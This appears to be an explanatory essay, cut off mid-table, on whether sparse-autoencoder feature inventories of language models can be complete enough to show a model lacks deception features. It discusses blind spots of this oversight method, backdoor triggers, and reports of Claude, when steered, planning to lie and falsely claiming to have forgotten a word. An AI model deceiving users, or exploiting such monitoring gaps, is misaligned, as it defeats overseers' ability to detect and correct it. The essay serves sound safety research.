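# Do Unexplained Dictionary Latents Undermine Claims That a Feature Inventory Is Complete?

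## Feature inventories and what it means to call one complete

A feature inventory is a list of the variables that a language model represents internally while it processes text. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, build these lists for both scientific interest and safety. If a list included every such variable, someone could read it and report that a given danger, such as a disposition to deceive users, was absent. But existing lists have gaps. Some entries have no good description, and the entries together never fully reconstruct the model's internal state. Researchers disagree about how much these gaps matter, and their disagreement is harder to follow because "complete" can refer to at least three different claims.

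### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After each layer, the model has a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each of these vectors has 4,096 entries. Each layer reads the vector and adds its own output to it, so later layers can use the results of earlier ones. This running sum is called the residual stream.

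Each entry in an activation vector rarely stands for just one thing, so listing the entries does not list the features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes the picture that most of this work assumes instead. A feature is a direction in the space of activations, and an activation is a weighted sum of such directions, with each weight giving the strength of one feature. A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 exactly perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. A model can therefore store more features than it has dimensions, with some interference between them, which is called superposition. The interference does little harm when features are rare, because two rare features seldom occur together. In the paper's simplest demonstration, tiny networks were trained to compress five features into two dimensions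 and recover them. When the features were active all the time, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were mostly inactive, the networks began to store extra ones too, in directions that overlapped.

Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions of "feature" but did not firmly commit to any of them, which makes it hard to say what a complete list would contain. They also pointed out that some features must be very rare. Language models hold information about people with very modest public profiles, including several of the paper's authors, whose names presumably make up far less than one token in a million. A complete list would have to include features this rare.

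A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to recover the directions after the fact. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write it as an encoder and a decoder:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns an activation $\mathbf{x}$ of $n$ numbers into a much longer vector $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$ of $M$ numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each of the $M$ positions is a latent. The decoder multiplies each active latent by its own direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), adds the results together with a constant, and so produces $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, a rebuilt version of the activation. The function $\sigma$ does the zeroing. In a TopK SAE it keeps the $K$ largest values and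 discards the rest; in a JumpReLU SAE, the kind in Gemma Scope, it discards every value below a threshold that training sets separately for each latent. Training then minimises

$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0$$

where the first term is the squared size of the reconstruction error and the second counts the active latents. The mean of that count over many tokens is the L0 of the SAE. The two terms pull against each other: a larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents and a worse copy.

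Lieberum and colleagues use "latent" for an entry in the dictionary and "feature" for whatever the model itself represents. Earlier papers used one word for both. The distinction is useful because a claim of completeness is about how the dictionary's latents relate to the model's features.

The usual measure of the copy's quality is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which compares the SAE's error with the error of always guessing the average activation $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$:

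$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2}$$

A score of zero means the reconstruction is perfect, and a score of one means it is no better than predicting the average activation. Papers differ in the denominator they use. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu et al., 2024) defines explained variance with $\|\mathbf{x}\|_2^2$ as the denominator, without subtracting the mean. This denominator is larger whenever the average activation differs from zero, which makes the same error look smaller, so figures from different papers are not always directly comparable.

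### What the published dictionaries cover

A dictionary suite is a published set of SAEs that covers every layer of a model. Gemma Scope, from Google DeepMind, has more than 400 SAEs in its main release, or more than 2,000 counting the versions that differ only in sparsity. Together the main-release SAEs hold over 30 million latents, though Lieberum and colleagues expect that many of them overlap. Training took more than a fifth of the computing power that went into GPT-3. Llama Scope has 256 SAEs: 32 layers, four sites in each layer and two dictionary sizes. (At one of the four sites the network is a transcoder, which predicts the output of a sublayer from its input instead of copying an activation.)

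McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, extended the approach to the Gemma 3 models and added versions for chat-tuned models. They also trained some dictionaries that span several layers, because a model may spread a single feature over several layers, and a separate SAE for each layer then gives an incomplete picture. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides layer-by-layer SAEs for seven Qwen models.

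| Suite | Described by | Models | Coverage | Latents per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, parts of 27B | All layers of 2B and 9B, three sites | 16K to 131K on all layers, up to 1M on a few |
| Llama Scope | He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | All layers, four sites | 32K and 128K |
| Gemma Scope 2 | McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | All layers, three sites, some multi-layer | 16K and 256K on all layers, up to 1M on four |
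| Qwen-Scope | *Qwen-Scope* | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | All layers, residual stream | 32K to 128K |

Much wider dictionaries exist for two proprietary models, both now long superseded. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained one with 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each covers a single layer, while the suites are broader but less fine-grained, so none of them is both broad and fine-grained. A dictionary can also have far fewer working entries than latents. About 65% of the latents in the 34-million dictionary were dead, meaning they never became active over a sample of 10 million tokens.

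### How a latent gets its label

Training a dictionary produces directions without descriptions of what they represent. Nobody can read 30 million latents by hand, so researchers use a language model to describe them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical procedure, which anyone can rerun because the code is published.

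They first run 10 million tokens of web text through the model, in stretches of 256 tokens, and record where each latent is active. This step already excludes some latents. In a 131,000-latent dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, on average 15% were never active, and 30% were active no more than 200 times. With stretches of 1,024 tokens, only 5% stayed inactive, and on a text collection closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% did. So a latent can lack a label just because nobody ran text that activates it.

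For each remaining latent, an explainer model (Llama 3.1 70B) receives 40 snippets of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked, and writes a short description. One latent was active on phrases like "circle back" and "forced to retreat", and the explainer described it as words for directional movement, often a return or a reversal. A description based only on very strong activations tends to be crisp but miss the weaker cases, while one based on the whole range can be too vague to be useful.

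A scorer model then receives the description and other snippets, 100 on which the latent is active and 100 on which it is not. In *detection* scoring, it picks out the snippets that activate the latent. In *fuzzing*, it sees snippets with certain tokens marked and judges whether the marks are in the right places. An older method, *simulation*, takes far more compute. The scorer predicts the latent's strength at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values.

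The last step is to decide how low a latent's score must be for it to count as unexplained, and the procedure doesn't set that threshold. The explainer writes something for every latent it sees, and Paulo et al. expect the latents it can't explain to get low scores. He et al. chose a lenient threshold. They had GPT-4o describe a sample of Llama Scope latents from the 20 contexts that activated each one most, and rate the pattern from 1 (none discernible) to 5 (clear, with no exceptions). They counted only latents rated 1 as uninterpretable, which came to about 10%. A latent with a broad theme but no structure was rated 2, so it counted as interpretable. A stricter threshold would have produced a larger unlabelled share from the same ratings. The scores are also unstable, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of their variance to choices in the pipeline.

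A latent with a failing score can still have an effect that is easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues found one that has no simple description in terms of the text that activates it, and its detection score was 0.6, where guessing would give about 0.5. But it makes the model produce words related to reputation. It would still count as unlabelled on most thresholds.

The labels matter because most users of a dictionary work with them. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) studied what fine-tuning changes inside Gemma 3 1B. He used Gemma Scope 2 to find the latents that fine-tuning disturbed most, fetched their descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts them, and had another language model sort the descriptions into seven categories, including "safety". Such an analysis categorizes a badly described latent by its bad description and leaves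 out the reconstruction error.

### The activation as a sum of four parts

Templeton and colleagues write the rebuilt activation as a constant plus a weighted sum of latent directions. If one adds back the error, and sorts the latents by whether they have a description that passes the threshold, the result is an exact identity:

$$\mathbf{x} \;=\; \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} \;+\; \sum_{i \in L} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i \;+\; \sum_{i \in U} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i \;+\; \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}(\mathbf{x})$$

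Here $L$ is the set of labelled latents, $U$ is the set of unlabelled ones, and $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction error. The bias $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ is the same for every token, so it carries no information about any particular text. The remainder is the sum of the last two terms.

The remainder consists of the unlabelled latents and the error $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$. One can count the unlabelled latents, look at what activates each, or switch one off and watch the output. Moving the threshold moves latents between $U$ and $L$. The error is a different vector at every token, with no list of parts to inspect, and it does not depend on the labelling. It can also be large. In the three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents were active on the average token and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance,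 which leaves up to 35% in $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$. Adding the FVU to the share of the unlabelled latents does not give the size of the remainder. If $\mathbf{u}$ is the unlabelled sum, then $\|\mathbf{u}+\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}\|^2 = \|\mathbf{u}\|^2 + \|\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}\|^2 + 2\,\mathbf{u}\cdot\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$, and the last term can be positive or negative.

A feature that the dictionary never learned can be split between a learned latent and the error in this sum. Suppose the feature has unit direction $\mathbf{v}$, and the nearest latent has unit direction $\mathbf{d}$, with cosine similarity $c$ between them. The encoder may then activate that latent with strength $c$. This adds $c\,\mathbf{d}$ to the sum under that latent's label and leaves $\mathbf{v} - c\,\mathbf{d}$ in the error. The two parts have squared lengths $c^2$ and $1-c^2$, so with a similarity of 0.6,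 36% of the missing feature's squared length appears under the other latent's label and 64% in the error.

Llama Scope appears to contain a real case. At layer 15, the 128K dictionary has a latent that is active only on text about Brexit. The 32K dictionary has no such latent, and its most similar one is a general latent for historical movements. Llama Scope presents this as evidence that wider dictionaries learn new features, though it is one example from one layer. The example still suggests that the 32K dictionary probably represents part of Brexit with its "historical movements" latent, whose label nobody would think to question.

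An inventory can therefore lack more than the remainder, as defined here, contains. Part of a blended feature sits among the labelled latents, and scoring is unlikely to reveal it. If a rare feature accounts for one in a thousand of a latent's activations, a random sample of 100 activating snippets has a 90% chance of containing no instance of it. Dictionaries also tend to miss rare features, since Templeton and colleagues found that the rarer a concept is, the wider the dictionary has to be before a latent for it appears. They say that their own set is incomplete. Lieberum and colleagues listed how much SAEs miss, and how much it matters, as an open problem in 2024, and McDougall and colleagues listed it again a year later in nearly the same words.

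### Safety by enumeration

Completeness matters so much because of a proposal now called enumerative safety. Elhage and colleagues wanted to be confident that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. Testing does not provide that confidence. In *Interpretability Dreams*, an informal note on the field's goals, Olah (2023) writes that machine learning normally deals in averages over a distribution of inputs, whereas the worry is about worst cases and inputs unlike any that came up in testing.

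A model has a finite number of features, so an inventory of them offers a way to make claims about its behaviour without testing an endless range of inputs. If all of the model's behaviour has to run through its features, a statement about every feature is in a sense a statement about everything the model can do. Elhage and colleagues describe this as having a universal quantifier over the basic units of the network. They also point out that going through the whole list might reveal a danger that nobody had thought to test for.

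Superposition prevents us from enumerating features by counting neurons, because features don't line up with neurons and somebody has to find their directions. The paper considers training models without superposition, which would probably reduce performance considerably, and finding the directions in an ordinary model afterwards, as SAEs do. It also warns that descriptions valid only on a narrow slice of inputs are not enough, because a safety claim has to hold across the full distribution and outside it. SAEs are trained on samples of text, and they degrade away from those samples, though sometimes only mildly. For SAEs that He and colleagues trained on documents of up to 1,024 tokens, reconstruction loss was 12% higher near the end of 8,192-token documents.

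Olah calls the proposal "a vague, highly speculative idea" and gives it a significant chance of not working. In a footnote, Elhage and colleagues withdraw its most natural version, in which the goal is to find that a model has no feature for deceptive behaviour. Any model that represents the world well will represent deception, because the world contains it. The more useful claim would be that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits, which are groups of connected features that together carry out some piece of the model's computation.

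They were right to expect such features. Templeton and colleagues found latents for deception, power-seeking and sycophancy in Claude 3 Sonnet, and cautioned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. But the footnote's version still requires completeness. To say that *no* deception feature feeds into a circuit, one needs to have all the deception features and to know that nothing reaches the circuit through the error term.

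### Three strengths of completeness claim

In the weakest sense of "complete", the dictionary reconstructs nearly all the variance, so $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ is small. This is easy to check, but whether the error counts as small depends on how it is measured. Gao and colleagues replaced the original activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from their 16-million-latent SAE and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. On a common scale, where removing the activations entirely scores zero, the SAE scored 98.2%. On another, GPT-4 dropped to the level of a model trained with 10% of its compute. They prefer the second scale because removing the residual stream does so much damage that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison.

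Even perfect reconstruction would be limited evidence that a feature inventory is complete. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct every activation exactly by giving each possible activation its own latent. That dictionary would reveal nothing about how the model works.

A second claim is that every latent has a good label, so $U$ is empty. By the lenient standard in Llama Scope, about one latent in ten lacks one. The claim is also more about the dictionary than the model, since an SAE with only ten latents would satisfy it if all ten were well labeled.

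The strongest claim of completeness is that the inventory lists every variable the model uses. Only this claim justifies concluding that a feature is absent because we did not find it. Nobody can check the claim directly, because there is no independent list to compare the inventory with. Elhage and colleagues worked with toy models partly because they knew the true features of those models in advance.

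The first two claims do not imply the third, because a dictionary could reconstruct everything from well-labelled latents that do not correspond to the model's own variables. Lieberum and colleagues raise this possibility: the pressure for sparsity may favour one latent for a frequent combination, such as "red triangle", over separate latents for the colour and the shape. The third claim also does not require the first, because it concerns only the variables that a model *uses*. An activation may contain variance that no later computation acts on, and a list could omit that variance and still be complete in this sense. FVU alone therefore cannot establish or refute the third claim.

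The third claim is stronger than a safety argument requires. The inventory only has to contain every feature that matters to the question being asked, so someone looking for deception can do without a feature for Brexit. But they need some reason to think that the other missing features are also irrelevant to deception, and neither the FVU nor the share of labelled latents provides one.

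## The case that the remainder defeats a completeness claim

Suppose someone reads a whole feature inventory and finds nothing dangerous in it. They have shown that nothing dangerous is on the list. To turn this into a claim about the model, they also have to say something about what the list leaves out, and the argument against completeness claims is that they can't. It has six premises:

1. A safety claim such as "no feature makes this model deceive its users" covers every feature the model uses.
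2. A single feature that does make the model deceive its users would refute the claim.
3. So an inventory proves the claim only if it contains every feature the model uses, or if separate evidence shows that the missing ones are harmless.
4. Existing inventories leave a remainder that nobody has read: latents without a good label, and an error vector with no list of parts.
5. The remainder can hold features that the model uses, and these can be strong enough to change its output.
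6. Nobody has separate evidence that the features in the remainder are harmless.

It follows that existing inventories do not prove that no feature makes the model deceive its users.

Premises 1 to 3 are logical points about what a universal claim is and what it takes to prove one, so no discovery about language models could overturn them. One can still object that a safety argument doesn't need a universal claim about features. Premises 4 to 6 are empirical. Hardly anyone disputes that there is a remainder, but the claim that it can hold features that matter needs support. The claim that nobody has evidence that the remainder is harmless is the most open to attack, because on the structural reading much of the remainder tracks things like position and grammar.

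This argument shows only that a clean inventory does not rule out a dangerous feature, not that any model has one. Neel Nanda, who co-authored Gemma Scope, similarly argues in the 2025 essay *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* that it would be extremely difficult to prove that a model contains no circuit for deception, since a researcher who finds none may have overlooked it.

### How much a small error can carry

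The obvious reply is that the remainder is too small to have much effect if an SAE explains 80% or 90% of the variance.

Later layers read an activation mostly through weighted sums of its entries. Write one such readout as $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}$, where $\mathbf{w}$ is a vector of weights. The activation is the SAE's reconstruction plus the error, so the readout splits in the same way, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits what the error can add:

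$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{x}} + \mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}, \qquad |\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}| \le \|\mathbf{w}\|\,\|\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}\|$$

Suppose that mean-subtracted activations have a norm (length) of 100 and that the FVU is 0.2. The FVU compares squared lengths, so the error has a norm of about $100\sqrt{0.2} \approx 45$. If $\mathbf{w}$ has norm 1, the error can shift the readout by as much as 45, even though the SAE explains 80% of the variance. A direction that carries only 1% of the variance still has a typical size of $100\sqrt{0.01} = 10$. An SAE that explains 99% of the variance could miss that direction, and if a readout lined up with it, about 10 units of that readout would correspond to no latent. To reduce the error's norm to 1, the SAE would have to explain 99.99% of the variance.

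Most readouts will fall far short of this bound. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a readout that points in a random direction picks up only about $45/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.7$ from an error of norm 45, so the norm does not by itself show that anything important is missing. But training shapes readouts to pick up the features that the model uses, so if one of those features is in the error, some readout probably points at it.

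The FVU is also an average over tokens, and I think this matters more for safety than the square root does.

A dictionary could miss a rare feature entirely without changing the first six decimal places of the FVU, even if the feature is large when active. A feature that is active on one token in a million, with a strength of 30, adds only $30^2/10^6 = 0.0009$ to an average squared norm of 10,000, or about nine parts in a hundred million. On the token where it is active, the feature would be nearly a third as long as the activation.

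Variance is a poor guide to importance even for features that are always active. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to output two features of a string of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned to output both perfectly on inputs they had not seen. According to the summary in *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last layer before the output and the hard one for only about 5%, even though each determined one output.

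An SAE trained on that layer would reduce its squared error about ten times as much by learning the easy feature as by learning the hard one. These are toy networks, and Lampinen and colleagues report that a different architecture, optimiser or task can shift or even reverse the bias. Still, the experiment is a counterexample to the idea that what an SAE leaves out must matter less to the model.

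### Features too rare to find

Those calculations show that the remainder *could* hold features that matter. The best-known argument that it does hold a great many features is Olah's short note "The Dark Matter of Neural Networks?", in the July 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, whose notes Anthropic asks readers to treat like remarks at a lab meeting. Anthropic's researchers had just found 13 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including some for San Francisco neighbourhoods. But Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops in the city and about which streets cross. Olah estimated that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks, which suggests that Claude has at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary contained.

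He compared these features to dark matter, which astronomers know only by its effects. They might be the vast majority of all features, and those below some level of rarity might be impossible to find unless dictionary learning becomes orders of magnitude more efficient. The estimate assumes that a model has a feature for each thing it can answer questions about, but a model might store its knowledge in some other way.

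Templeton and colleagues had already run a more systematic check on the same model. They gave it a prompt naming a concept, took the five latents most active on the final token, generated a label for each, and had a person judge whether any label specifically picked out the concept. Claude could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in the 34-million-latent dictionary. The true figure could be higher, since a borough's latent might rank sixth or be active on another token. It could also be lower, because the rater accepted some loose matches. For example, a latent labeled as representing mid-20th-century physicists, especially Richard Feynman, would just barely have counted as a Feynman latent.

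They then tested what decides whether a concept gets a latent, using 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods). It depended mostly on how often the concept appeared in the text. A dictionary had an even chance of containing a concept whose frequency was slightly below one divided by the dictionary's number of live latents. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live latents, so it had an even chance of containing a concept somewhat rarer than one token in 12 million. By the same rule, a dictionary would need around a billion live latents, some 80 times as many, to have an even chance of containing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

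The number of live latents grew more slowly than dictionary width. About 2% of latents were dead in the dictionary with 1 million, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million. The largest dictionary was 32 times as wide as the smallest but had only about 11 times as many live latents, although Templeton and colleagues expected better training to help. They had no estimate of the total number of features and no way to know when they had found them all, and they thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short. Finding every feature in every layer with their methods would take much more compute than training the model did.

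### What has followed since 2024

Both findings are more than two years old, and the public suites released since have not grown wider. The widest dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2 have about a million latents, so if the same rule holds for Gemma 3, they begin to miss concepts when their frequency falls to about one token in a million.

The rule itself may be optimistic. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treated an SAE as having a fixed number of latents to divide among features. If each feature is either on or off, the best use of $N$ latents is to cover the $N$ most common features, which fits what Templeton and colleagues saw. But some features may be manifolds, which vary continuously along a curve or surface. The day of the week, for example, might be a position on a circle. An SAE can keep lowering its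 loss by using more and more latents on such a feature, each covering a small part of it.

Suppose the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a feature with $n$ latents falls as $n^{-\beta}$. When $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of features that the SAE discovers grows only as

$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, for example, a dictionary 100 times as wide finds only about 29 times as many features. In one simulation, a single very common manifold took up most of an SAE's 100 million latents, and the SAE found just 3 million features. Michaud and colleagues could not tell whether real SAEs behave this way. Their most reassuring result was that on toy manifolds whose points also varied in strength, the SAEs stopped adding latents early.

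As real dictionaries get larger, they both add new latents and split old ones. Templeton and colleagues found that one San Francisco latent in their smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. They also found a group of earthquake latents in the two larger dictionaries that had no nearby counterpart in the smallest. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes the more pessimistic view that many of the extra latents in a wide dictionary are only narrower versions of old ones.

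Coverage checks can also mislead. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched latents from image models to human-annotated concepts. The matching score of an *untrained* SAE rose steadily as its dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 latents, because a larger pool offers more chance matches. A rising count of covered concepts is therefore weak evidence of progress unless researchers subtract an untrained baseline.

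Other work treats the missing features as a training problem that better methods could solve. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialised SAEs for rare concepts. Someone has to choose those concepts, so this should help more with dangers they already suspect than with ones nobody has thought of. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) traces part of the difficulty to the speed of learning. If frequencies fall off as $i^{-\alpha}$ over $K$ features, ordinary training takes at least $K^\alpha$ times as long to learn the slowest direction as the fastest. The proposed method cancels this factor and improved the learning of rare features on a synthetic benchmark with 16,384 known features and one latent available for each. That is progress on the question Olah left open, but a benchmark with a known list of features can't show how many a real model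 has.

### From no proof to a probability

So the argument succeeds against a *proof* of absence. Few safety decisions rest on proof, though, and a clean inventory might still make a dangerous feature much less likely. Let $p$ be the probability, before anyone searches, that the model has such a feature, and let $c$ be the chance that a search would find it if it existed. If the search finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives

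$$P(\text{dangerous feature} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p\,(1-c)}{p\,(1-c) + (1-p)}$$

As an illustration, if $p$ is 10% and $c$ is 95%, a clean search lowers the probability to about 0.6%. If $c$ is 60%, the London figure, it falls to about 4%, and if $c$ is 1%, only to 9.9%. The remainder limits how reassuring a clean search can be, but it never makes a dangerous feature more likely than it was before the search.

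The conclusion then depends on $c$, which is the chance of finding a *dangerous* feature, not the share of all features that the dictionary contains. If Olah is right that a dictionary holds 1% of the features or fewer, and dangerous features are a random draw from the whole population, a clean search is almost no evidence that they are absent. But a dictionary contains nearly all the common features, so if dangerous features are common, the same search is strong evidence that they are absent. To show that absence remains in serious doubt, the argument must also assume that dangerous features are rare, faint, or hard to label.

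Some evidence goes against this premise. Templeton and colleagues considered their dictionary far from complete, but they still found latents in it for treacherous turns, for biding one's time and hiding one's strength, and for making biological weapons. Some of the latents also affected behaviour. When the researchers amplified one for secrecy, Claude planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user.

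In another test, the researchers asked Claude to forget a word. Claude cannot do this, but it replied that it had. A latent for internal conflict was active just before the reply, and when the researchers increased its activation, Claude replied that it still remembered the word. Both latents came from the smallest of the three dictionaries. A rare kind of deception may well draw on common features like these. However, the researchers searched for such examples, and a latent for the topic of betrayal need not be the variable a model would use to betray someone.

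Several latents together can also represent a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues note that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Likewise, if a scheme needs three features, a search can detect it by finding any one of them. If each has a 60% chance of being in the dictionary, and the three are independent, the chance that all three are missing is about 6%. Independence is a generous assumption, since features that occur only in the same rare situation will tend to be missing together. Someone who reads the labels one by one might also not notice what two harmless-looking latents mean in combination.

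Some dangers are rare by design. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input, and the feature that detects the trigger may never be active on ordinary text. Whether a dictionary includes a feature may depend on how often the feature is active in the dictionary's own training text. For Claude 3 Sonnet, that text contained none of the human–assistant dialogue used to fine-tune the model, so a feature active only in such dialogue would have had a frequency of zero.

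The same latents did respond sensibly to images, which were even further from their training text. But Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, gives a reason for caution. He derived conditions that the latents of an optimal dictionary must satisfy, for example that no latent is active only when another particular latent is active. Real SAEs met these conditions on their training data but increasingly failed them on more distant data. The experiments by Lampinen and colleagues also give reason for caution, since features that a network learned late, or that were complex to compute, tended to carry less variance. A disposition to deceive that emerged during fine-tuning might be both late and complex.

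The difficulty of labelling some latents is weaker evidence against completeness. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) suggests that a latent may be hard to describe because it covers one small patch of a curved concept and makes sense only together with its neighbours. In that case, a missing label is hardly evidence of danger. The paper also warns that inspecting such a latent alone can produce a spurious meaning, which is arguably worse for an inventory because the latent then counts as explained.

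Olah's note includes a parenthetical remark that rare features are "less important, since they're uncommon". This is right for predicting text, because a rarely active feature has little effect on the average loss. It doesn't carry over to a safety claim about the worst case. A feature active on one token in a billion would still be active about a thousand times in a trillion tokens of use, which might matter if the feature represented sabotage rather than, say, a coffee shop.

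A commenter on Nanda's essay suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the 0.1% that might contain a deception circuit, so they wouldn't need to interpret the remainder. Another commenter doubted that any existing explanation covers more than 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models that researchers have tried to explain. Nanda agreed that running only the understood part might work with a stricter definition of "understand" than the field now uses. But he thought an SAE's reconstruction could still carry a lot of information that the labels miss, both in the exact strengths of the latents and in latents that don't quite mean what their labels say.

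## The case that the remainder is mostly structural

Researchers have examined part of the remainder, and much of what they found is mundane: variables for how far the model is into a sentence, which letter the next word is likely to start with, and how confident the prediction should be. The argument against completeness claims treats the remainder as if it could contain anything, but on the structural reading, most of it consists of variables like these. A model needs them on nearly every token, and examples of text describe them poorly. If this reading is right, an inventory that leaves them undescribed omits little that bears on deception or sabotage.

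Most of the evidence comes from *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025), which studied dense latents, the ones active on more than 10% of tokens. SAE training penalises activity, so an ideal dictionary would have only rarely active latents. Real dictionaries also have some that are active on 10% to 50% of tokens and have no obvious meaning. Researchers did not know whether these were by-products of training or reflected something in the model.

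### Removing the dense directions

Suppose SAE training produces dense latents whatever data it gets. Then a new SAE should still have them after someone deletes the directions that the old ones occupied. Sun and colleagues tried this on layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. They trained an SAE, collected the directions of its dense latents, and removed from every activation the part that lies in the subspace those directions span:

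$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - P\,\mathbf{x}$$

Here $P$ is the projection onto that subspace. An SAE trained on $\mathbf{x}'$ had almost no dense latents. When the subspace of an equal number of ordinary latents was removed instead, the SAE trained on those activations had many dense latents. Both results held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training did not eliminate dense latents, whose number levelled off within about 100,000 steps.

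So something in this subspace causes dense latents to form, but that doesn't make every dense latent a feature. Sun and colleagues suspect that some are noisy mixtures of many sparse features, and removing the subspace would eliminate those too. An earlier workshop version of their paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that SAEs trained from different random starting points agree on the dense subspace but not on the individual latents within it. The subspace is therefore better evidence about the model than any one dense latent.

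### Latents in opposite pairs

Most of the very dense latents come in antipodal pairs, meaning two latents that point in nearly opposite directions. An SAE's latents cannot be negative, so a variable that varies in both directions needs one latent for each. Sun and colleagues measured this with an antipodality score for each latent $i$:

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\Big(\text{sim}\big(\mathbf{w}^{(i)}_{\text{enc}}, \mathbf{w}^{(j)}_{\text{enc}}\big)\cdot \text{sim}\big(\mathbf{w}^{(i)}_{\text{dec}}, \mathbf{w}^{(j)}_{\text{dec}}\big)\Big)$$

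where sim is cosine similarity and the vectors are the two latents' encoder and decoder weights. If both similarities are near −1, their product is near 1. (Two near-duplicates would also score near 1, but there were none.) Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The same trend appeared in GPT-2 and in both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

Dorrell showed that the pairs follow from the training objective. He worked out the optimal dictionary for a single variable when the sparsity penalty is small. If the variable is at its minimum on more than half of the tokens, one latent is enough. Otherwise the optimum is two opposite latents that meet at the variable's median. Neither can then be active on more than half of the tokens, which matches the observed densities. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found a compatible result on synthetic data, where an SAE whose latents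 can be negative needed only one latent in place of each pair.

The dictionary thus creates the pair by splitting a single dense variable in the model. An inventory that lists both halves has two entries for one feature. Neither half has a natural description on its own, because it indicates only which side of its median the variable is on.

### What the dense latents track

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B into six classes, using an automated test for each.

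| Class | Test | Cut-off | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text | Above 0.4 in size | Place in the sentence, paragraph or text |
| Context-binding | Share of changes under steering that go the intended way | Above 75% | Current topic |
| Nullspace | Share of encoder weight in the ten directions that affect token scores least | Above 0.2 | Output confidence, for some |
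| Alphabet | Share of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens with the same first letter | At least 90% | First letter of the next token |
| Meaningful-word | AUC for predicting activity from whether the token is a content word | Above 0.75 | Content words versus function words |
| Principal-component | Cosine similarity with the direction of greatest variance | Above 0.75 | Unknown |

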